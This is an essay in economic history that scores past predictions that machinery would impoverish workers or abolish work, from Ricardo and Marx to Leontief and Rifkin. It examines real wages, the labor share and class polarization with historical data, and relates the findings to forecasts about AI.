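# The track record of predictions that automation would impoverish workers or end work, and what it implies for AI

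## What did the forecasts claim, and how can they be scored?

Since the Industrial Revolution, economists, political writers and officials have predicted that machines would impoverish workers, divide society into a few owners and many poor people, or leave most people without jobs. Thomas Mortimer, an English writer on commerce, said in 1772 that he hoped never to see sawmills, because they would put thousands of people out of useful work. The classical economist David Ricardo had long thought machinery good for everyone, but announced in 1821 that he had changed his mind. The worry returned in the Great Depression, in the United States of the early 1960s, with the spread of the microchip in the 1980s and 1990s, and most recently with artificial intelligence (AI).

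*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) divides long-standing anxiety about technology into three fears. The first is that machines will replace workers and so cause unemployment and inequality. The second is that industrial work, or the lack of any work, will degrade people. The third is the opposite fear, that invention is running out and growth will stall. The forecasts of Marx and his successors belong mostly with the fear of replacement, and the three economic historians reach a mixed verdict on that fear.

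They find that predictions of mass joblessness were mostly wrong, and that large-scale technological unemployment did not occur during Britain's Industrial Revolution. Workers of the time complained of long factory hours, which would be unlikely if work were scarce. The machine-breaking riots had mixed causes. The Luddites of Nottingham cared more about low wages than about machines as such, though the wool-croppers of Yorkshire clearly did want to slow mechanization. Factories still wiped out the handloom weavers' trade within about a generation, and the incomes of most people who worked at home fell while factory wages rose. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, they argue that the case for pessimism is stronger for wages than for unemployment.

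Evidence from a single period can refute a forecast about jobs while partly supporting one about pay, so later forecasts about jobs and pay also need to be scored separately.

Marx and Engels, in *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), described a society splitting into two hostile classes, and Marx returned to the condition of workers in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics, activists and writers, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on "cybernation", its term for production run by computers joined to self-regulating machines. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, set out his forecast in the Scientific American article *The Distribution of Work and Income* (1982) and in a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. Jeremy Rifkin, a social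 critic, published *The End of Work* in 1995. Since 2025, some writers have forecast AI disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy and the state because AI replaces their contributions.

| Year | Forecaster | Outcome predicted | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1848 | Marx and Engels | Wages fall toward bare subsistence; middle groups sink into the working class; workers grow politically stronger | None; already under way |
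| 1867 | Marx | The pool of unemployed grows with wealth; the worker's lot worsens whatever the pay | None |
| 1964 | Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution | Production needs less and less human labor; a permanent jobless class forms | No exact pace; radical measures needed "in the very near future" |
| 1982–83 | Leontief | Labor loses its place as the main factor of production; its pay and its share of income tend to fall | None |
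| 1995 | Rifkin, endorsing a union leader's estimate | As little as 2 percent of the labor force can produce all the goods the world demands | Within thirty years |
| 2025 on | Writers on AI disempowerment | People lose economic and political influence | Differs by author |

### Four separate claims

The outcomes in the table mix four claims: that jobs will disappear, that real wages will fall, that the labor share will fall, and that workers will lose political influence. Forecasters often fail to distinguish them. So do critics, who tend to refute the claim about jobs and treat the other three as refuted too.

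The claim about jobs concerns technological unemployment, the joblessness that arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. John Maynard Keynes made the phrase famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he called it a temporary phase of maladjustment. A forecaster has to specify whether jobs or hours will disappear. In the industrialized West, annual hours per employee fell from roughly 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, according to figures that Mokyr and colleagues take from the economic historian Angus Maddison. A prediction in 1870 that half of each worker's labor would vanish would have been right, but mass unemployment did not follow. Leontief used the term "voluntary technological unemployment" for the case in which families spend part of their higher earnings on leisure.

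A real wage is what a wage can buy, after allowing for changes in prices. Average real wages can hide differences between groups of workers. In Britain, the real wages of factory workers and handloom weavers moved in opposite directions over the same decades, so a forecast of falling wages means little unless the forecaster says whose wages will fall.

The labor share is the fraction of national income that people receive for working, as opposed to owning. It equals the average wage times the number of workers, divided by national income, and it falls whenever total pay grows more slowly than total income. That can happen while every worker gains. Take an invented economy in which prices stay constant:

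| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers employed | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Real wage per worker | $30,000 | $36,000 | +20% |
| Total wages | $3.00 million | $3.96 million | +32% |
| Owners' income | $2.00 million | $3.96 million | +98% |
| National income | $5.00 million | $7.92 million | +58% |
| Labor share | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

In this economy, more people work and each of them can buy a fifth more than before, but the labor share has dropped by ten percentage points because the owners' income nearly doubled. A forecast of mass unemployment or falling wages would have been wrong, while a forecast of a falling labor share would have been right. The labor share also differs from inequality in general, because an executive's salary counts as labor income. The gap between high and low pay can therefore widen a great deal while the labor share stays the same.

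Political influence is harder to measure because it covers votes, strikes, organization and ordinary people's ability to make governments respond. It doesn't necessarily rise or fall with the other three. Marx and Engels, for example, expected wages to fall and workers' political strength to grow, partly because railways would help them organize. Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors replaced, but remarked that the horses' story would have ended very differently if they had been able to vote. He predicted that workers would become economically redundant and looked to politics for the remedy.

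Leontief argued, in the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprinted, that cutting real wages can delay the replacement of workers, just as smaller oat rations could have delayed the replacement of horses. He thought the delay would be short, because machines keep improving and wages can fall only so far. Meanwhile, employment figures may look healthy because pay has fallen, and a critic who looks only at jobs will miss the fall in pay.

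### The scoring rule

Scoring a forecast requires identifying the outcome it predicted, the deadline, the conditions, and the mechanism (the chain of causes that was supposed to produce the outcome). If the conditions held and the outcome arrived on time through that mechanism, the forecast was right.

A forecast is *wrong* if its conditions held and its date passed without the predicted outcome. It is *early* if the outcome occurred after that date. An overdue forecast counts as wrong until the outcome occurs, because forecasters could otherwise claim indefinitely that they were just early. An undated forecast whose outcome has not occurred counts as unfulfilled so far.

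A forecast can be right about the mechanism but wrong about the outcome, and calling the whole forecast a failure ignores the part that was right. Akst's *Automation Anxiety* quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who warned in 1965 that machines threatened the office worker's sorting, filing and calculating skills. Computers did take over much of that work. Heilbroner also predicted that human labor itself would gradually become redundant, which did not happen over the following decades.

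Finally, a forecast may be *too vague to score*. Marx's 1867 claim that the worker's lot must worsen, whatever the pay, comes close, since no wage figures could refute it. Rifkin's forecast gives a percentage and a date, but it concerns the labor needed to produce *goods*, so it might come true even if most people still worked in services.

Scores also depend on when the forecast is checked. Leontief published his article in September 1982, when unemployment in the United States stood above 10 percent and had been rising from one business cycle to the next. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that his warning seemed on track at the time. Three decades later, Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) found that the steady rise in unemployment he predicted never came, but the rise in inequality and the shrinking opportunities for less-skilled workers did. Scoring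 each claim separately is the right approach, though inequality between workers is, again, different from the labor share.

Most of the arguments about these forecasts start with their conditions. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution predicted unprecedented disorder if the country did not adopt policies like the ones it proposed. It also predicted an end to significant job creation in private business if cybernation proved as effective in services as many experts expected. A critic has to check whether a condition was met before scoring the prediction that depends on it, but an unmet condition should not excuse everything the forecast got wrong.

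Keynes's essay is much easier to score than most of the forecasts in the table. Keynes predicted that compound growth in capital and technique would make the standard of life in "progressive countries" four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He added that the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or within sight of solution by then, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. He also suggested a fifteen-hour week as a way of sharing out the remaining work, but did not quite commit to it.

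Both conditions failed. A world war began nine years later, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. Strictly speaking, the forecast about the economic problem therefore no longer applies. But war and population growth were supposed to matter because they would keep people poor, and people in the rich countries became several times richer anyway. They did not cut their hours to match. The 1,500 hours a year that Maddison found for 1998 come to about 29 a week, spread over the whole year, and the decline since then has been modest. The failed conditions therefore do not explain why the fifteen-hour week has not arrived. Keynes was right that hours would fall, but with four years left in his forecast, they have fallen far less than he predicted.

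### Why lists of failed forecasts mislead

People usually cite these old forecasts to judge a new one. They treat the old forecasts as a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to suggest how likely the new one is to come true. If nine in ten past forecasts proved false, there is some reason to doubt the next. But this inference requires a representative sample of past forecasts, and the well-known lists are not one.

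For example, suppose that of forty warnings about machines, thirty fail and ten come true. An editor who collects twenty of the more colorful failures and two of the successes will show readers a failure rate of 91 percent, when the true rate was 75 percent.

The newsletter *Pessimists Archive* has compiled a decade-by-decade list of automation fears from the 1920s onward, and the news site Quartz has published a similar list, presented as highlights from 150 years. Both are useful as history, but neither is a random sample, and striking quotations are much more likely to be included than careful ones. The *Pessimists Archive* list does include defenders of automation, such as Henry Ford and the management writer Peter Drucker. Quartz quotes President Johnson's hopeful words about the automation commission he set up in the 1960s but leaves out the commission's conclusions.

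Those conclusions hold up well. According to Akst, the commission's 1966 report rejected the idea that technology explained a great deal of unemployment, but accepted that it displaced particular workers. The commission also worried that progress would strand people with little education. Ten years earlier, the sociologist Daniel Bell, who later served on the commission, had dismissed talk of unattended factories and a jobless population as "silly". He expected narrower problems, with older workers perhaps never finding suitable jobs again and districts decaying as their industries faded or moved. A tally that left out Bell and the commission would make the forecasters of the period look worse than they were.

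Sober forecasters also made mistakes. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, correctly argued against Heilbroner that families would find ways to spend rising incomes. But his forecast of average family income soon after 2000 was far too high. Akst puts it at more than $200,000 in current dollars.

Warnings that came true can also be overlooked because, once a trade has gone, the warning about it seems obvious. In the early 1990s *Newsweek* predicted poor prospects for bookkeepers, typists and copy-machine operators. That was a good forecast for typists, at least, but Quartz includes it as one more example of an anxiety that never changes.

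Lists also tend to omit qualifications. Sir James Steuart wrote in 1767 that machines would cause only temporary unemployment, and only if they were introduced very suddenly. Ricardo considered his own gloomy case restrictive and expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labor eventually. Mokyr and colleagues report these reservations, but a one-line entry under "economists who feared the machine" leaves them out, which makes a conditional forecast of temporary harm look like a failed prediction of permanent harm.

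The forecasts in the table were selected in large part because they are famous, so even if all five failed, that would not show that such forecasts always fail. We can still compare which causes each forecaster identified correctly and which they overlooked, and check whether the overlooked causes are still at work.

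## Did workers grow poorer, as Marx predicted?

Marx wrote about the future of wages for some twenty years, and his statements are not all consistent. In some he predicted *absolute immiseration*, a fall in workers' living standards. In others he predicted only *relative immiseration*, a fall in workers' share of income, which can happen while their living standards rise. Whether he was right depends largely on which of the two he meant.

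### What Marx wrote

Marx and Engels made the bleakest and best-known version of this prediction in *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848). They argued that machinery makes work so simple that a worker costs little more than the food and shelter he needs to stay alive and raise the next generation. They expected wages to fall as work became more repulsive. The laborer "sinks deeper and deeper" and becomes a pauper, they wrote, and pauperism grows faster than population and wealth.

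*Wage Labour and Capital*, based on lectures Marx gave in 1847, distinguishes between nominal wages (the money a worker receives), real wages (the goods that money buys) and relative wages (labor's share of the new value it creates, compared with capital's share). Marx illustrated relative wages with a small house that satisfies its owner while the neighboring houses are small, but seems like a hut when a palace goes up next door. Even if the house grows, its occupant will feel cramped as long as the palace grows just as fast. If wages rise 5 percent while profits rise 30 percent, workers can buy more, but their relative wage has fallen.

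Defenders of Marx often quote this passage, usually without its context. Marx introduced the rise in wages as "the most favorable case" for workers. He then asked whether wages really rise as capital grows, and warned his audience not to take the economists' word for it. By the end of *Wage Labour and Capital*, he argued that mechanization makes so many workers compete with one another that their wages "shrink together". In 1847, then, Marx thought rising wages with a falling share were the best workers could hope for, but expected them to do worse.

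He still expected worse in 1865, when he addressed the General Council of the First International, an association of European workers' groups. In that address, *Value, Price and Profit*, Marx concluded that the general tendency of capitalist production is to sink the average standard of wages. This was a forecast about living standards, not just about shares. Marx measured the "value of labour" by the work needed to produce a worker's necessities, which can fall while the worker eats as well as before. In his example, the price of a day's necessities falls from three shillings to two, the wage falls with it, and the employer's profit rises from three shillings to four. But he also concluded that the value of labor tends toward its "minimum limit", which he had defined as what workers physically need to survive and have children. He thought trade unions could slow the fall but not reverse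 it.

The first volume of *Capital* appeared two years later. In its twenty-fifth chapter, "The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation", Marx wrote that the worker's lot must grow worse as capital accumulates, "be his payment high or low". The misery he listed included exhausting toil, ignorance and mental degradation as well as poverty. He added that many circumstances modify the law in practice, which he would not analyze in that chapter.

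### How machinery was supposed to hold wages down

The mechanism starts with competition between employers. In the 1847 lectures, Marx imagined a linen manufacturer who learns to make a yard of cloth in the time his rivals need for half a yard. He has far more linen to sell, so he prices it slightly below theirs and takes some of their customers. The rivals can survive only by installing the same machines. Once they all have, the price drops to the new cost of production, the extra profit disappears, and the competition starts again with better machines.

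Mechanization changes what employers spend their money on. Marx divided capital into "constant" capital, which pays for machines, buildings and materials, and "variable" capital, which pays wages. He thought wages had made up half of capital in spinning at the start of the eighteenth century and only an eighth by his own time. Total spending on wages can still rise as its share falls. In his example, capital triples from £6,000 to £18,000 while the share spent on wages drops from 50 to 20 percent, so wage spending rises from £3,000 to £3,600. If the share had stayed at 50 percent, capital would have needed to grow by only 20 percent to produce the same increase.

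Demand for labor therefore grows more slowly than capital. If it also grows more slowly than the number of people looking for work, the surplus workers join what Marx called the *industrial reserve army*, the unemployed and underemployed. He included factory workers whom employers hire and lay off as trade changes, farm workers ready to leave for the towns, and people barely earning a living in declining handicrafts. Their competition holds down the pay of those who have jobs and pushes them to accept longer hours, which lets employers manage with even fewer people.

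Marx thought that rising wages would lead employers to replace workers with machines, which would push wages back down. Between 1849 and 1859, war, railways and mines drew men away from English farms, and weekly farm wages in Wiltshire rose from seven shillings to eight. Farmers responded by buying machinery, and soon they again had more laborers than they needed.

An invented country can show how the parts fit together. Its employers pay each worker £50 a year:

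| Year | Capital | Part spent on wages | Total wages | Jobs at £50 | People wanting work | Reserve army |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100m | 50% | £50m | 1.0m | 1.05m | 0.05m |
| 20 | £200m | 30% | £60m | 1.2m | 1.4m | 0.2m |
| 40 | £400m | 20% | £80m | 1.6m | 1.9m | 0.3m |

Over forty years capital quadruples, but jobs grow by only 60 percent while the workforce grows by about 80 percent. The reserve army of unemployed workers becomes six times as large, so employers can easily replace anyone who asks for more than £50.

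But wages rise if capital grows somewhat faster. If it reaches £600 million by year 40, employers have £120 million for wages, enough for 2.4 million jobs at the old wage. Only 1.9 million people want work, so employers bid against one another until the wage reaches about £63. The outcome depends on whether accumulation creates jobs faster than mechanization removes them. Marx believed that mechanization would remove them faster, partly because mergers and credit let large firms re-equip all at once, but he gave no way to calculate either rate.

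Prices also matter. If machinery halves the price of everything workers buy by year 40, £50 then buys twice as much, so real wages have doubled even though the reserve army has grown.

### The debt to Ricardo

In his 1865 address, Marx credited several earlier economists, including John Barton and David Ricardo, with the idea that capital can grow faster than the demand for labor. Ricardo set out his version in a chapter on machinery that he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. In a normal year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves £2,000 in profit.

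One year the capitalist sets half his men to building a machine. At the end of it he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. His total wealth is unchanged, and he takes his usual income of £2,000. But that leaves only £5,500 for wages, so he can employ fewer than half as many people as before. Because his own income has not fallen, he has no reason to avoid the change. Ricardo concluded that workers were correct, not prejudiced, in thinking that machinery often harmed them.

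Ricardo did not think the harm would last. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real inventions arrive gradually. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more, and their savings would soon restore the demand for labor. He expected that demand to keep rising as capital grew, but by a shrinking proportion of each increase. Marx accepted the shrinking proportion but rejected the recovery. He argued that displacement never stops, because firms keep replacing worn-out equipment with machines that need fewer workers.

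### Absolute, relative or neither

Samuel Hollander, a historian of economic thought, argued in *Marx and Malthusianism* (1984) that Marx predicted a long decline in real wages. On Hollander's reading, population grows faster when wages are higher and stops growing when they cover only bare physical subsistence. As mechanization slows the growth of demand for labor, a lower wage is enough to make the workforce grow as fast as demand.

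The economist Enrico Sergio Levrero rejects this account in *Marx on absolute and relative wages* (2009). Levrero points out that Marx saw no fixed link between wages and population, since workers might spend a raise on comforts instead of more children. Marx also thought "subsistence" had a historical and moral element, so it included whatever workers in a given country had come to regard as necessary. Wages then depend on bargaining, and therefore on unemployment, organization and politics. According to Levrero, Marx thought the usual outcome was that workers' share fell while the quantity of goods they received grew. However, in the sentence from *Capital* that Levrero quotes as support, Marx says only that this combination is possible.

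A 1971 socialist article, *Relative Wages*, defends the relative reading more simply, arguing that if misery grows even when wages are high, misery cannot mean destitution. This is a good argument about *Capital*, but it does not explain away the *Manifesto*. Some defenders reply that in the 1850s Marx stopped predicting falling living standards, but this is hard to reconcile with what he told the First International in 1865.

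It is also possible that the theory yields no prediction about wages or shares at all. Let *v* be wages as a fraction of capital and *r* the profit rate. The labor share of income is then

labor share = *v* / (*v* + *r*)

In the invented country, a steady profit rate of 20 percent would give a labor share of 71 percent at the start, 60 percent in year 20 and 50 percent in year 40. But Marx also expected the profit rate to fall. If it had fallen to 8 percent by year 40, the labor share would be back at 71 percent. Of Marx's two best-known tendencies, less spending on wages per pound of capital lowers the labor share, while less profit per pound of capital raises it. Levrero adds that a falling profit rate follows only with extra assumptions about the kind of technical progress and about how the split between wages and profits changes.

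The philosopher Neven Sesardić has objected that the relative reading may be untestable, since rising wages cannot count against it. This objection is strong against the phrase "be his payment high or low" alone, but weak against *Wage Labour and Capital*, which defines the relative wage in terms of shares. National accounts report a very close measure, the labor share, and a long rise in it would refute the prediction.

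Even the broader list of miseries in *Capital* is partly testable. Marx cited a medical officer's figures for the average age at death in Manchester, which was 17 in the laboring class and 38 in the upper middle class. These averages were so low mainly because many children died. Life expectancy at birth in England and Wales has risen from around 40 in the early 1840s to around 80 now. As for ignorance, about two-thirds of grooms and half of brides could sign the marriage register in 1840, and nearly all could by 1900. The claim that work itself grows more degrading is much harder to check.

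### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845, at the end of a very bad half-century for British wages. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, named the period after him. During Engels' pause, output per worker rose much faster than real wages. Allen estimates that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose 46 percent and the real wage only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage 123 percent. His annual growth rates show when the pattern changed:

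| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The labor share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the mid-nineteenth, then returned to its old level by about 1900. Capital's share rose from 20 percent to more than 40 percent by mid-century, as the shares of both workers and landowners fell. The profit rate rose from about 10 percent to more than 20.

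These figures are less reliable than they look. Estimates of national output exist for only five years between 1760 and 1860, and Allen filled the gaps by interpolation. He calculated profits as what remained after wages and rents, so an error in any of the other figures also distorts the profit share. His headline shares also use constant prices. In current prices, the labor share fell only from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841.

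Economic historians disagree about the wages too. Allen's series revises one by Charles Feinstein, who found very little improvement before the middle of the century. Gregory Clark, whose series is more optimistic, argues that manual workers' real incomes rose much more than output per person, so that workers rather than capitalists gained the most from the Industrial Revolution. His conclusion depends on slow growth in output as well as fast growth in wages. He estimates that output per person rose 29 percent between 1760 and 1860, while the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates 73 percent.

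Much of the difference comes from a dispute about incomes in 1801. Clark thinks that tax evasion hid a large amount of property income that year, which would mean Britain started richer and grew more slowly afterward. Allen replies that Clark's evidence comes from newly signed leases, and that new rents exceeded average rents during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars. Several estimates of national income made at the time were also closer to the older figure. Allen has the stronger argument, and he adds that even Clark's wage series shows a pause, though a milder one.

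In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts later questioned whether labor's share of national income fell much. He found that wages lagged behind productivity when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, but roughly kept pace when adjusted for the prices of what they produced, so labor's share changed little. If Crafts is right, the period that inspired Marx's prediction offers only weak support for even the relative reading of it.

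None of these series shows a long decline in the average real wage. At worst, it stayed flat for about thirty years while the country grew richer.

### Why the pause ended

Marx thought wages stagnated because employers had so much machinery that they needed too few workers. Allen instead attributes the stagnation to a shortage of capital. In his model, invention made each worker as productive as several had been before, so the new industries needed more machines and their growing towns needed more houses and roads. Employers could not easily use extra labor in place of this capital, so its owners collected most of the gains. They saved and invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century the stock of capital had caught up. From then on, higher productivity raised wages.

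Marx also described capitalists reinvesting their profits, but he wrongly expected the new investment mainly to replace workers. In Allen's model, it raises demand for them. Economists describe the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily employers swap capital for labor when the relative cost of the two changes. If it is below one, as Allen finds for Britain in this period, growth in capital per worker eventually raises labor's share of income. If it is above one, that growth lowers labor's share, though wages may still rise.

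Allen used the model to simulate other conditions. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not rise. When he removed population growth, wages nearly kept up with output, the pause in wages disappeared, and income did not shift markedly to property owners. Rapid population growth was therefore part of the cause, as Malthus would have expected. But wages rose after 1860 even though Britain's population grew just as quickly.

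Allen's model fits the history well, partly because he chose its settings to match income shares in 1770 and 1860. Its accuracy in those two years is therefore not evidence for the model, but its match with the timing in between and the broad trends after 1860 is better evidence. Other historians blame wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws (tariffs on imported grain until 1846) for the stagnation, and credit cheap American grain for part of the later recovery. Allen considers these influences secondary because his model reproduces the main pattern without them. They could still have been important, since different causes can produce a similar curve.

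*Capital* came out in 1867, when average real wages had already been rising for about 25 years. Marx had seen some of the evidence. He called the increase in farm wages during the 1850s practically insignificant, although wages for some of the poorest laborers in Dorset had risen from seven shillings to nine and grain had become cheaper. He attributed the increase to a temporary shortage of labor that machinery had already ended, but it was an early part of the longest rise in wages Britain had ever had.

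### The handloom weavers

The *Manifesto* was accurate about some workers, whose losses are hidden by averages. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s. According to the wage historian George Henry Wood, their average earnings fell from around 20 shillings a week in the first decade of the nineteenth century to a little over 6 in the 1830s. Prices also fell, but by far less, so the weavers grew poorer in absolute terms. By 1850 only about 40,000 weavers remained, and a decade or so later the trade had almost vanished.

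Marx's mechanism describes the handloom weavers' case well. Weaving plain cloth was easy to learn, so newcomers kept entering the trade even as pay fell. Power looms then made cloth so cheaply that handloom weavers could compete only by accepting lower and lower pay. Many were too old or lived too far from the mills to switch to factory work, and factory owners often preferred to hire women and children. The weavers closely fit what Marx called the "stagnant" part of the reserve army, whose members come from handicrafts that machines are destroying.

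Marx was wrong to treat the weavers as typical of the whole working class. The machines that ruined them also lowered the price of cotton cloth for everyone else, and the next generation found work in other trades. But later economic growth did very little for a weaver who was forty in 1820.

### Wages since the pause

British real wages more than quadrupled over the twentieth century, on top of the doubling that Allen found between 1840 and 1900, and workers earned them in far fewer hours. Pauperism also declined. The share of people in England and Wales receiving poor relief on an average day fell from about one in eighteen in 1850 to about one in forty in 1900. Part of that decline reflects stricter rules, since officials in the 1870s set out to deny relief to people living at home. Even so, pauperism plainly did not grow faster than population and wealth, as the *Manifesto* had claimed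 it would. Rising living standards helped persuade the German socialist Eduard Bernstein to revise Marx's theory in the 1890s.

American wages followed a similar course for a long time. Clarence Long found that real wages in manufacturing rose by about half between 1860 and 1890, and Albert Rees found that they rose another 37 percent by 1914. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, calculates that hourly pay for typical workers rose 91 percent between 1948 and 1973, almost as much as productivity.

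After that, pay grew more slowly than productivity. By the institute's figures, productivity rose 62 percent from 1979 to 2020, while typical hourly pay rose 17.5 percent. The Pew Research Center reported in 2018 that average hourly earnings for rank-and-file American workers bought slightly less than they had in January 1973. That comparison leaves out health insurance and other benefits, which grew, and uses a price index that probably overstates inflation. British real wages barely grew in the fifteen years after the 2008 financial crisis. Pay stagnated for long periods in both countries, but it started from a level several times higher than in Marx's day and did not fall back to subsistence.

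Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) compares recent American decades with early industrial Britain because both combined rapid technical progress with stagnant typical wages and soaring profits. But much of the American gap between productivity and typical pay comes from growing inequality among workers. That inequality does not change the split between labor and capital, so this part of the gap does not support Marx.

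### The labor share since 1900

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), Thomas Piketty estimates that owners of capital took 35 to 40 percent of British income in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, 20 to 25 percent in the middle of the twentieth, and 25 to 30 percent by about 2010. Labor's share therefore rose a good deal, then fell part of the way back. In 1939 Keynes called the stability of labor's share "a bit of a miracle", and economists after the war often treated it as nearly constant.

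The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has measured labor's share of American business output since 1947. The share stayed in the low to mid sixties until about 2000, then fell to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest figure in the series. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labor's share of corporate income had fallen about five percentage points worldwide since the mid-1970s. They attributed roughly half of this decline to cheaper equipment, especially computers, which led firms to replace labor with capital.

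How much of the decline is real depends on several accounting choices:

- **Self-employment.** A shopkeeper's income is part wage and part profit, and statisticians have to guess the split. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013) found that about a third of the decline in the published American figure came from the way the bureau made that guess.
- **Housing.** Rents count as capital income, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Matthew Rognlie (2015) found that housing accounted for the whole long-run rise in capital's share since the Second World War, once he had subtracted depreciation.
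- **Software and research.** Statisticians once treated this spending as a business expense and now treat it as investment, which adds to measured capital income. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) found that the change accounts for essentially all of the American decline.

When Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) removed housing and treated the self-employed consistently across countries, the labor share looked fairly stable in most rich economies but still fell in the United States. The American decline is therefore the best established, though its size remains in dispute. The argument about software is partly about what "capital" means. If a firm spends more on programs it owns and less on people, its owners collect more of its income, regardless of how accountants used to classify the spending.

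The cause of the decline in labor's share matters as much as its size, because it affects what further investment will do. Karabarbounis and Neiman's explanation, that cheaper capital lowers labor's share, requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one. Allen's account of the nineteenth century requires an elasticity below one, which is also what many studies of modern economies estimate. If Allen's condition still holds, further investment should eventually raise labor's share, as it did after 1850, but if Karabarbounis and Neiman are right, it will lower that share further.

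### The scores

Marx's prediction was wrong as a forecast of absolute impoverishment. The *Manifesto* describes workers as already growing poorer in 1848, but the average worker was not. The 1865 address predicts a general tendency for wages to fall, but real wages rose for more than a century in both Britain and the United States. The handloom weavers show that the mechanism can operate in one trade with terrible results, but Marx's claim was much broader.

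Marx's prediction of relative immiseration, that workers' share of income would fall, held up better. Labor's share fell during Engels' pause, by between almost nothing and ten percentage points, so Marx was describing his own time fairly well when he lectured on relative wages in 1847. But the share recovered by 1900 and rose further in Britain, so his prediction of a lasting decline failed for over a century. The decline in the American share since 2000 is the best modern evidence for it. However, Marx expected the share to fall because a growing reserve army of the unemployed would weaken workers, and American unemployment in early 2023 was the lowest since 1969. Elsby and colleagues suggest that American firms moved labor-intensive production abroad, which a Marxist could describe as drawing on a reserve army in other countries. This is a reasonable extension of Marx's theory, since he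 saw capitalism as a world market, but he did not predict it. The prediction is unfulfilled so far, though the American share has recently moved in the direction he expected.

If the theory implies no particular path for wages or shares, it makes no prediction about them to check. The rise in wages after 1840 then doesn't count against Marx, but nobody can cite the recent fall in the labor share as proof that he was right.

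## Did society split into owners and workers?

Marx and Engels wrote in the *Manifesto* that society was "more and more splitting up into two great hostile camps". One was the bourgeoisie, who own factories and other capital. The other was the proletariat, who own no capital and live by selling their labor. This forecast of *class polarization* combines several predictions, and each could come true without the others:

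- Artisans, shopkeepers and peasants lose their independence and become wage workers.
- Firms grow larger, and capital gathers in fewer hands.
- The groups between owner and worker disappear.
- The two remaining classes grow more hostile until the workers overthrow the owners.

The prediction that firms would grow larger and fewer needs to be judged separately from the prediction that wealth would collect in fewer hands, because thousands of people can own shares in one large company. Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist hostile to socialism, insisted on this distinction in *The Concentration of Fortunes*.

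Marx did not always expect the middle class to disappear. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, manuscripts from 1861 to 1863, he criticized Ricardo for overlooking the constant growth of the middle classes, who live off the revenues of capitalists and landlords and help protect both groups from the workers. Marx never published the remark, and the socialist parties of the next generation learned his prediction that society would split into two camps.

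### Bernstein checks the figures

Eduard Bernstein helped write the 1891 program of the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), which rested on Marx's theory. He later came to doubt much of that theory, and in *Evolutionary Socialism* (1899) he compared it with tax returns and business censuses.

If the middle was disappearing, tax collectors should have found fewer people with moderate incomes, but they found more. In England, the number of families with £150 to £500 a year rose from about 300,000 in 1851 to 990,000 in 1881, while the population grew by about 30 percent. In Prussia, the number of people with more than about £150 rose sevenfold in forty years while the population doubled. Bernstein conceded that new territory, higher prices and changes in tax assessment had inflated the Prussian increase. His figures for Saxony, the most industrial German state, are more detailed:

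| Annual income | Taxpayers, 1879 | Taxpayers, 1894 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £40 | 828,686 | 972,257 | +17% |
| £40–80 | 165,362 | 357,974 | +116% |
| £80–165 | 61,810 | 106,136 | +72% |
| £165–480 | 24,072 | 41,890 | +74% |
| £480–2,700 | 4,683 | 10,518 | +125% |
| Over £2,700 | 238 | 886 | +272% |

The poorest group shrank from 76 to 65 percent of taxpayers. Every group above it grew faster than the total number of taxpayers, but the richest group grew fastest. August Bebel, the SPD's leader, cited income figures from Saxony in *Concentration of Wealth* as evidence that wealth was becoming concentrated among fewer people.

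Bernstein's counts refute the claim that moderate incomes were dying out, but they don't show whether incomes were becoming more or less equal. If every income in a town doubles, a clerk who earned £100 crosses the £150 line, though his share of the town's income stays the same.

Bernstein also argued that joint-stock companies were spreading ownership. A new British sewing-thread trust had 12,300 investors, and the grocery company Lipton had 74,262 shareholders. He admitted that many of these people were hardly capitalists and that one rich man could appear on several companies' shareholder lists.

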